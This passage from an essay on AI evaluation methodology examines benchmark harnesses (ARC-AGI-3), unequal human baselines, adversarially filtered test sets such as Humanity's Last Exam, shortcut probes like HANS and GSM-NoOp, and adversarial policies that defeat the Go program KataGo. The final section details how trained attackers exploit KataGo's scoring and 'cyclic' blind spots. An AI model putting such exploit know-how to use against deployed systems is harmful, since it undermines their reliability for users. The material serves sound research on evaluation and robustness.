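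The paper supports this with an experiment in which outside researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, which the foundation then tested on the others. On a variant of TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% in the bare harness and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% in both. The paper concludes that models can perceive the games well enough through the existing interface, and that success with a custom harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

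The evidence for perception is good, at least for TR87, because a model that couldn't make out the grid would not have scored 97.1%. The other conclusion is weaker, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the harness worked on one but failed on the other. BP35 was also much harder for people, with ARC Prize listing 2 finishers in 14 attempts, against 6 in 12 for TR87.

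The Duke harness let the model run code to search its record of past moves, which would otherwise have filled up the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. This helps the model remember, and it isn't specific to one game. The 0.0% on TR87 was an artifact and doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could not work out a game like it. The zero on BP35 now counts for more, because changing the harness did not remove it.

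### What the harness made the models forget

OpenAI examined the same question after its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

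OpenAI ran the public games with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarized the record when it grew too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI sells the features it was recommending. Its published comparison also changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The public games are easier than the private ones, and models may have seen them before. But the same model played the same games both times, so prior exposure can't easily explain the difference. Neither setting contains any advice about the games, and both are part of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so the foundation's worry about human insight hidden in a harness doesn't fit them well.

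ARC Prize wrote that humans and AI received identical information. That may be true of what appeared on the screen, but the AI's reasoning was erased after each move, while the human players could remember theirs.

The model did have some memory, however. It was told in the official instructions that its whole reply would be carried over to the next turn, so it could have written its plans there. The bare harness therefore tests a real skill, deciding what to write down. That skill is part of what the test should measure if the claim is that a model can manage on its own under any conditions. If the claim is that a model can explore a game and infer the rules, having to write everything down is an added demand, and it most affects models trained to do their thinking in private.

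### Two harnesses, two claims

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning and summarizes long histories. The benchmark's owner had therefore found the same effect as OpenAI.

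| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | Private | 0.2% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two Astra figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, its score with the standard harness fell to 17.5%, while with the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

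ARC Prize concludes that the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation will report both scores from now on.

This is the right way to treat the results, since 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct measurements of the same model. But it leaves open which score is better evidence about the claim that made the benchmark famous, that AI can't learn unfamiliar games the way people do. The adapter's score seems better, because the adapter removes an obstacle that human players never faced and adds no information about the games. ARC Prize still believes that a future general AI should be able to succeed in the standard harness. That may well be true, but failing there doesn't necessarily show that a system lacks the abilities the benchmark was built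 to measure.

Using the same standard harness for every model also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between companies. Identical conditions are neutral only if they hurt all the models about equally, which is what DIF analysis checks for a single test item. The published comparisons so far cover only OpenAI's models. They show that the harness understated what those models could do, but they don't show that it favored Anthropic or Google, whose models may have lost just as much. Adapter scores for several companies would help settle this, but they will also be biased, because a company with better memory software will rank higher even if its model is no better at working out games.

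### The March scores in hindsight

The scores below 1% showed that the models of March 2026 could hardly play these games alone in that harness. They were weaker evidence than they seemed that the models couldn't explore and infer rules, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 97.1% on one game with help searching its own history. Custom harnesses from Duke and the company Symbolica had also solved all three games released early.

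The harness does not explain the whole failure, however. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier games after OpenAI's changes. And scores in the standard harness rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 62.7% for Astra in about six months, a much larger gain than switching harnesses produced. The March models were considerably worse at the games than Astra, even if other things also held them back.

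Some of that gain may come from better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and used a compact shorthand it invented for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A model that writes like this loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning, so the rise from 0.2% reflects both better play and better coping with the harness. We would have to run GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the private games with their reasoning preserved to learn whether they would have scored 2% or 20%, and so how much of the March failure was due to forgetting.

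The March results were least useful as a forecast. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. By September, Astra with the adapter was using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

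## Comparing people and machines on equal terms

If people pass a test and a model fails it, we can infer that the model lacks something people have, but only if both faced similar obstacles. The people and models that played ARC-AGI-3 faced different ones.

Psychologists who study babies and animals also have to work out whether a failure shows a lack of knowledge or some other limitation. Babies who drop their toys without seeming to care what happens next may have poor control of their hands rather than no knowledge of gravity. When researchers show them puppet shows instead, babies look longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers had a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky raised among people who taught him sign language.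 Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses both cases to argue that machines deserve the same care.

### Ways to match the limits

Firestone makes three proposals, all illustrated with image-recognition programs. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a program label a cat as a dog, which some researchers took as proof that machines process images very differently from people. But the program reads the exact value of every pixel, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. Another team put a model of the retina in front of several programs and searched for changes that still made them mislabel pictures. Those changes made the cats look doglike to people too, and people who glimpsed the pictures called them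 dogs.

Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some programs confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the same picture as gray bars above a swirl, but the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. That makes the program's answer less bizarre, but agreement above chance doesn't show that people and the program see the picture in the same way.

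When the limits on people and machines can't be equalized, Firestone suggests adapting the task to each. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch is made slightly smaller. The accuracy of image programs declined gradually on the same patches, so researchers concluded that the programs recognize objects in a fundamentally different way. However, the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing a program, its accuracy dropped sharply too. This kind of adaptation is the easiest to abuse, because a researcher could keep changing the machine's task until the machine passes, so the change needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result.

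One failure remained after all three checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them scored at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Giving the networks human limits would not have helped them, both sides had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably real for these networks.

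Kim's team had gone further and blamed a fundamental weakness of networks that lack feedback connections, which let later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that such tasks might not require feedback. Firestone describes an early version of their solution as inefficient, so the gap between six examples and a million still counts against the networks as learners.

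### Practice for the people, none for the models

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject-verb pair ("man" and "holds") sits inside another ("keys" and "are"). Linguists call this kind of nesting recursion, and many consider it a hallmark of human language.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They gave each model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong verb forms. In sentences like "The keys that the man holds", the models almost always preferred the right form of the inner verb, "holds". When a phrase like "near the cabinets" came before that verb, they did worse than chance if the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of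 it were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds".

The human results came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). It tested 61 Italian psychology students, who read 540 sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed an error. The students had instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer. They still did only marginally better than chance on the inner verb of the hardest sentences (p = 0.028).

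The models had no instructions, practice or feedback. Lampinen therefore repeated the test with two sizes of a later model, Chinchilla, and put two or eight example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) summarizes the results. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as the students and beat them on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version beat them on almost every structure. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. The two-example prompt contained less information than the students had received.

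Chinchilla is also a stronger model than GPT-2, so the reversal isn't due to the prompt alone. But the same models did better with eight examples than with two, which shows that preparation mattered. Two sentences can hardly teach a model English grammar from scratch, though they may show it which noun to attend to. Lampinen's result therefore refutes the claim that language models can't handle nested sentences as well as people do. GPT-2's failure is still good evidence about how GPT-2 completes such sentences without help.

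### Underrating and overrating machines

The students sometimes missed errors even in easy sentences, which the researchers attributed to lapses of attention. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to excuse such slips in people but count every one against a model. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

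In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two other biases. One, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else may have blocked the ability. The obstacle can be an added demand or a lack of computation. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing before it answers, had to decide what was too big in a sentence about someone who had to buy larger jars for some glow sticks. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The obstacle can also lie inside the model. Networks trained on clock arithmetic have learned a general method but kept making errors because memorized answers interfered with it.

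The other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing an ability because it works differently from ours. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add, as long as the method works for new numbers, unlike a table of memorized sums.

The opposite error, anthropomorphism, is to assume from a correct answer that the model reached it as a person would and has all the other abilities that this would imply. Millière and Rathkopf warn against correcting either error by committing the other. They also consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They accept human thought as a starting point but not as a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes how the human brain implements it, no experiment could show that a computer has it.

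### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found both overrating and underrating. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids either as images or as text with a number for each color, and had to give both the rule and the answer.

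The researchers then judged whether each rule used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. In one puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4, working from text, proposed finding the numbers that appeared least often and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

| Model (with programming tools) | Correct answers, text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers, images | Intended rule stated, images |
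|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, answered 73.0% correctly, and only about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Given the puzzles as text, o3 was more accurate than people, but it gave the right answer with the intended rule on at most 55% of them. The same figure for people is less certain, because about 19% of the rules behind their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. It is about 67% if those rules matched the intended rule as often as the rest did, and 54%, about the same as o3's, if none of them did.

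ConceptARC is meant to test general concepts, so it isn't chauvinism to mark down a working rule that relies on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the colors. If someone renumbered the colors, Claude's rule could give a different answer to the same puzzle. Marking down such a rule would be chauvinism if the claim were only that o3 can solve these puzzles. The comparison with people is still unequal, since people never saw the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they did, but nobody has tested this.

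On the image puzzles, accuracy understated what the models had worked out. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, and they often misjudged the grid's size, so a wrong grid was weak evidence that a model had missed the concept. The stated rules seem a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers, because the grid followed the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. But o3 did not state the intended rule on 60% of the image puzzles, and these results can't show how often that was because it misread the picture rather than missed the pattern.

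### Which people, and under what conditions

A human score depends on the test's set-up as much as a model's score does. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, another 28 reported one without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit.

Kang's team then tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they answered 66.9% correctly. When they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score but 6 beat the second. The second set-up is closer to how the models took the test, so it is the better basis for claiming that models outperform people.

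Even that set-up may have been unfair to people. On V*, a test of small details in large images, they scored 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's paper reports a human score of 98.95%. The two studies used different questions and answer formats, but Kang and colleagues also note that their participants could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on the screen.

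The comparison also depends on which people take the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, hired 24 researchers with relevant experience and used the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. This baseline can be higher than any one expert's score. If two experts each succeed on half the tasks, independently of each other, the better attempt succeeds on 75%. A model as good as either expert, with one attempt per task, could therefore score 25 points below the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to justify their choice of people and baseline and to disclose important differences between the human and AI tests.

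Sometimes people don't agree on an answer. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social support. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time, and on social support only 45%, which is below chance. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people rated the statement's supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. Participants often reported high confidence in such intermediate ratings, so a middling score didn't necessarily mean they were unsure.

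Scoring against the majority answer can also make a model look superhuman when it detects nothing that people miss. Suppose 70% of people find a remark ironic. A randomly chosen person matches the majority 70% of the time, while a model that always says "ironic" scores 100%. A model that said "ironic" 70% of the time would resemble the population better but score 30 points lower. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the whole spread of people's answers with the model's when the claim is that a model is humanlike. They chose benchmarks on subjective topics, so their results don't give a reason to doubt the answer keys of mathematics tests.

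### Should a general system need preparation?

The people in these studies rarely started without preparation. The Italian students practiced, and *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began. The studies therefore give little support to the argument that a truly general system shouldn't need example sentences or a specially adapted task because a person can just sit down and start.

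People also come to tests with practice that nobody records. In a pilot with 29 participants, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) compared people who had never taken part in language-processing studies with a sample not screened for such experience. The newcomers did better with helpful instructions and much worse with misleading ones. Experienced participants may have guessed the real task and ignored the instructions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some human baselines include practice from earlier studies.

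The skeptic is right that failing without examples counts against some claims, such as a company's claim that its model can handle unfamiliar work without guidance, even if the model succeeds when given examples. Whether people need less preparation than models is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would have to test people and models both with and without preparation, and compare how much each group's scores drop without it. The grammar studies never tested people without instructions or practice. Measuring reading speed might help fill this gap, since psychologists already use it to study how people process mismatched verbs without asking them to judge the grammar.

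*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and models the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. This would have prevented the mismatch in the grammar studies, but the same conditions can still be harder for one side, as in the letter puzzles that require counting as well as analogy. Language models did worse on these puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders blamed the counting, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can glance back at the printed alphabet. Letting the models count with a program would make the test of analogy fairer, even though the conditions would be less alike.

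## Items selected or built to make a model fail

Some test builders choose or write items to make models fail. They can run a model on a large pool of items and keep the ones it gets wrong, write items to check whether models rely on a suspected shortcut, or search for inputs that defeat one particular system, as an attacker would.

Selecting or building test items to make a model fail produces low scores partly by design, so the scores can't measure how often a system fails in general. They may still reveal a real weakness.

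### Keeping the items that a model fails

Test builders began to filter items because ordinary datasets contain accidental clues. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on the second sentences alone, and it got 72.0% right. Nobody can judge how two sentences are related from only one of them, so the wording of the second sentence must often reveal the answer.

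An algorithm called AFLite, first proposed in *WinoGrande* (2019), removes such items without anyone having to identify the clue. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter test items separately from training items. Their version works as follows:

1. Train an adversary model, the model whose failures will shape the test, on a small part of the training data. Use it to convert every other item into a list of numbers.
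2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers, each on a different random part of the remaining training items.
3. Give each test item a predictability score, which is the share of the classifiers that answer it correctly.
4. Remove the items whose score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 75%, an item that 50 of 64 classifiers get right (78%) is out, and one that 40 get right (63%) stays in.
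5. Filter the training items in a similar way, and repeat from step 2 until a round removes very few of them.

AFLite's simple classifiers are too weak to do the task from scratch, but their inputs are numbers produced by a capable model already trained on it. They can therefore predict an item's answer either because the item contains a clue or because the capable model has learned to solve it, and AFLite removes the item in either case.

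Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and the test items of SNLI. Their results depend heavily on which model served as the adversary:

| Adversary model | RoBERTa's accuracy | People's accuracy | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full dataset) | 92.6% | 88.1% | −4.5 points |
| ESIM, an older model | 78.9% | 82.3% | 3.4 points |
| BERT | 71.4% | 80.3% | 8.9 points |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 77.8% | 15.2 points |

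RoBERTa beat people on the full dataset but scored 15 points below them after it was used to filter the dataset. The smaller training set doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the original scores had overestimated the models, and the 72% accuracy achieved with only half of each question supports this. But part of the reversal comes from choosing the items using a model's predictions rather than people's. Keeping the items that people found hardest would make people look worse. People's accuracy also fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

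### What filtering does to a comparison of models

Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, then scored all 18 on the remaining items. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model as the adversary, none scored above 45%.

The two results are compatible. A model that scores 90% on a test fails 10% of the items. If it scores 45% on the filtered items, it fails 55% of them, and those failures are all among the original 10%. The filtered items can therefore be at most 10/55, or about 18%, of the original test. The 45% is the model's accuracy on that small part, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the model's accuracy at judging how sentences are related.

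Filtering also changed the rankings. On MNLI, the strongest adversaries left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few items can change a model's rank. On two multiple-choice commonsense datasets, scores fell less and better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the adversary.

Filtering test items with a model, called the adversary, lowered that model's own results most. When Phang's team scored a model on items filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Suppose two equally good models each fail 100 of the same 1,000 items, and 40 of these failures are shared. On a test made of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. A model that shares more errors with the adversary will score closer to zero.

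Writing items to fool a model can cause the same problem. For the ANLI dataset, workers wrote sentence pairs and were rewarded when a model misjudged them. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored near chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. When a model scores below chance on items written to fool it, the score mostly reflects how the items were chosen. Phang and colleagues caution that they had only a few such datasets to study.

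Filtering may also select bad items. Five people had labeled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and stronger adversaries left more of the items on which those people disagreed. Some of these items may be hard enough for careless annotators to get wrong, some may be ambiguous, and some may have the wrong label. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many were of each kind. Like Ying's team, they suggest scoring models against the full spread of people's labels on such items. They also advise against using the adversary to measure how hard a filtered test is.

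A filtered test can show that models still make errors that a high average score hides. It is poor evidence of how common those errors are, and a ranking based on it needs to be checked with several adversaries.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known recent test built by filtering. It has 2,500 public questions, written by nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Question writers had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and a question with a short exact answer went forward only if the models failed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this screening and went to human reviewers.

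*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) filtered its questions using models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. These four scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The *Nature* paper describes the low scores as "partially by design". The scores weren't exactly zero because models answer somewhat at random, so a model that failed a question during filtering may get it right later.

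DeepSeek R1 came out after the questions had been collected, so it was not used to filter them. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1 on the full exam. So the questions were hard for good models of that period in general, not just for the models used to filter them. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. The low scores at launch were reasonable evidence that models at the time could not answer these questions, but no evidence about what share of expert questions they could answer. Estimating that share would have required keeping the questions that the models got right.

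Filtering also makes errors in the answer key more common, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong official answer appears to fail, and the question is kept. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of those passed the filter, they would number 2,100, or 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers were then the main safeguard, but Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

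Several groups later checked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI tools and found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's organizers then commissioned their own reviews. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of the questions in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% across the whole exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

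These figures measure different things, because an expert can disagree with a correct answer and a published paper can be wrong. But even the lowest is high for an exam on which the best models had scored under 10%, and it limits the scores that later models can reach by answering correctly.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores. On the text questions whose wording or official answer had changed, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 14% to 52% on these questions and from 33% to 43% on all the text questions. The two gains suggest that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the text questions.

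The corrections hardly affected the order of the seven models in the published comparison, but they weakened the finding that models are badly overconfident on this exam, since a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

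Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes one of the models they ranked. They also used models' answers to help find and repair errors, which could favor corrections that agree with the models. But human experts made the final decisions, and every model scored higher after the corrections, including those from Alibaba's competitors.

### Items that test a suspected shortcut

Instead of waiting for a filter to turn up failures, a researcher can state in advance what they think a model is doing wrong and write items that would expose it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in 2019 with HANS, a test for models trained on sentence pairs like those in SNLI. They suspected that such models say "implied" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. HANS tests three forms of the shortcut, with pairs like these:

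| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | The judge was thanked by the baker. | The judge thanked the baker. |
| The words appear there in an unbroken run | The lawyer near the dancer sang. | The dancer sang. |
| The words form a complete clause there | If the pilot slept, the nurse left. | The pilot slept. |

Each prediction can turn out false, which is an advantage over filtering. A model that doesn't use the shortcut will pass HANS, whereas an adversary is bound to do badly on items chosen from its own failures. Le Bras and colleagues tested RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, on the items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It got 88.4% right for shared words, but only 28.2% for unbroken runs and 21.7% for complete clauses. So it mostly avoided the simplest form of the shortcut but usually relied on the other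 two.

These failures show a real weakness, because English grammar determines the correct answers and the errors follow the pattern that the hypothesis predicted. A RoBERTa model trained on the SNLI items that AFLite had kept scored 46.3% on unbroken runs and 38.5% on complete clauses, compared with 19.6% and 13.8% after training on a random sample of the same size. This suggests that the shortcut came largely from the training data and not from a fixed limit of the model. But Le Bras and colleagues report scores only for items where "not implied" is correct, so a model that had just become more reluctant to say "implied" would also have improved. Scores on the HANS items where "implied" is correct would separate the two explanations.

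HANS doesn't measure how often RoBERTa misjudges ordinary sentences. Pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning are rare outside the test, so a model could rely on word overlap and still score over 90% on SNLI.

### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) studied how models solve GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They suspected that models matched the problems to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning about them. To test this, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions.

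Mirzadeh and colleagues made a set called GSM-NoOp by adding a clause to math word problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably match patterns rather than reason formally.

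The two experiments differ greatly in strength. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with new names and numbers on 20 of the models. Because 50 versions of one problem aren't independent of each other, the researchers used a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's team had tried to keep the ranges similar. After accounting for this, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant.

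A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small change reliably. If a model gets 80% of 100 problems right, the standard error of its score is 4 points. The decline across most models adds little evidence, because they all took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would seem to decline. The experiment with names and numbers is therefore weak evidence against the models' reasoning.

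Długosz and colleagues did not study the irrelevant clauses, and their objections don't explain a 65-point drop. Mirzadeh's team also tested one obvious reason to excuse the drop, that the models treated every number in a problem as relevant. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that its solution didn't use. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

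Mirzadeh and colleagues say what they would expect of a grade-school student with real understanding, but they report no test of students for comparison. Students might be misled by the clause too, since school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), which describes an earlier test of this kind, cites research on how irrelevant information interferes with inattentive children's arithmetic.

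Testing people on the same problems would affect the claim that models lack something people have, but it isn't needed to show that these models were unreliable. Smaller kiwis still count toward the total, so 185 is wrong even if people give the same answer. The evidence doesn't support the broader conclusion that the models can't reason. In the kiwi problem, both models worked out Sunday's total and added the three days correctly, and their only error was to treat a remark about size as an instruction to subtract.

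Newer models have had similar trouble, though the evidence is thin. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla and concluded that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust to them. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points on GSM8K problems rewritten to change their meaning, depending on how strictly the rewrites were filtered. Changing a problem's meaning is different from adding irrelevant details, and some of the rewritten problems may have been harder. None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026, so the large drops on GSM-NoOp are a finding about models from 2024.

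### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to beat it. These programs don't play Go well in general, but they cause KataGo to make serious mistakes.

The earliest attack exploited a scoring rule. When people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones can't avoid capture and remove them before counting. The rules in this experiment, which are common in computer Go, count every stone still on the board as alive. The attacker claimed a small corner and scattered a few doomed stones across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo treated the game as won and passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's area didn't count as its territory, and it lost.

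KataGo would have won easily under human scoring, so many Go players objected that the loss was a technicality. They were right with respect to the claim that KataGo plays Go well as people understand the game. But KataGo takes the scoring rules as an input, so the loss is fair evidence that it did not always play well under the rules it had been given. The researchers then added a simple defense that stopped KataGo from passing while any territory was still open to dispute, which blocked the attack but introduced a new weakness.

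Researchers trained a new attacker against the defended version of KataGo, a Go program, and it found a flaw unrelated to scoring. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses a huge number of stones. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still worked when KataGo examined as many as ten million positions per move, so the losses weren't caused by too little search.

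The cyclic attack is much stronger evidence of a real weakness than the scoring attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it. So the flaw is not limited to KataGo, and exploiting it doesn't take inhuman precision. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) adds that people can easily handle the positions that make KataGo fail.

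KataGo's developer tried to remove the flaw by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training. This made attacks harder but didn't stop them:

| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The two win rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer version had 16 times as many positions to work with. In both cases, the researchers took an older attacker and trained it further against the updated program. They also tested other defenses, including a different type of neural network, and newly trained attackers beat those too. The May 2024 version appears to be the latest with published results, so it isn't clear whether current versions have the same flaw.

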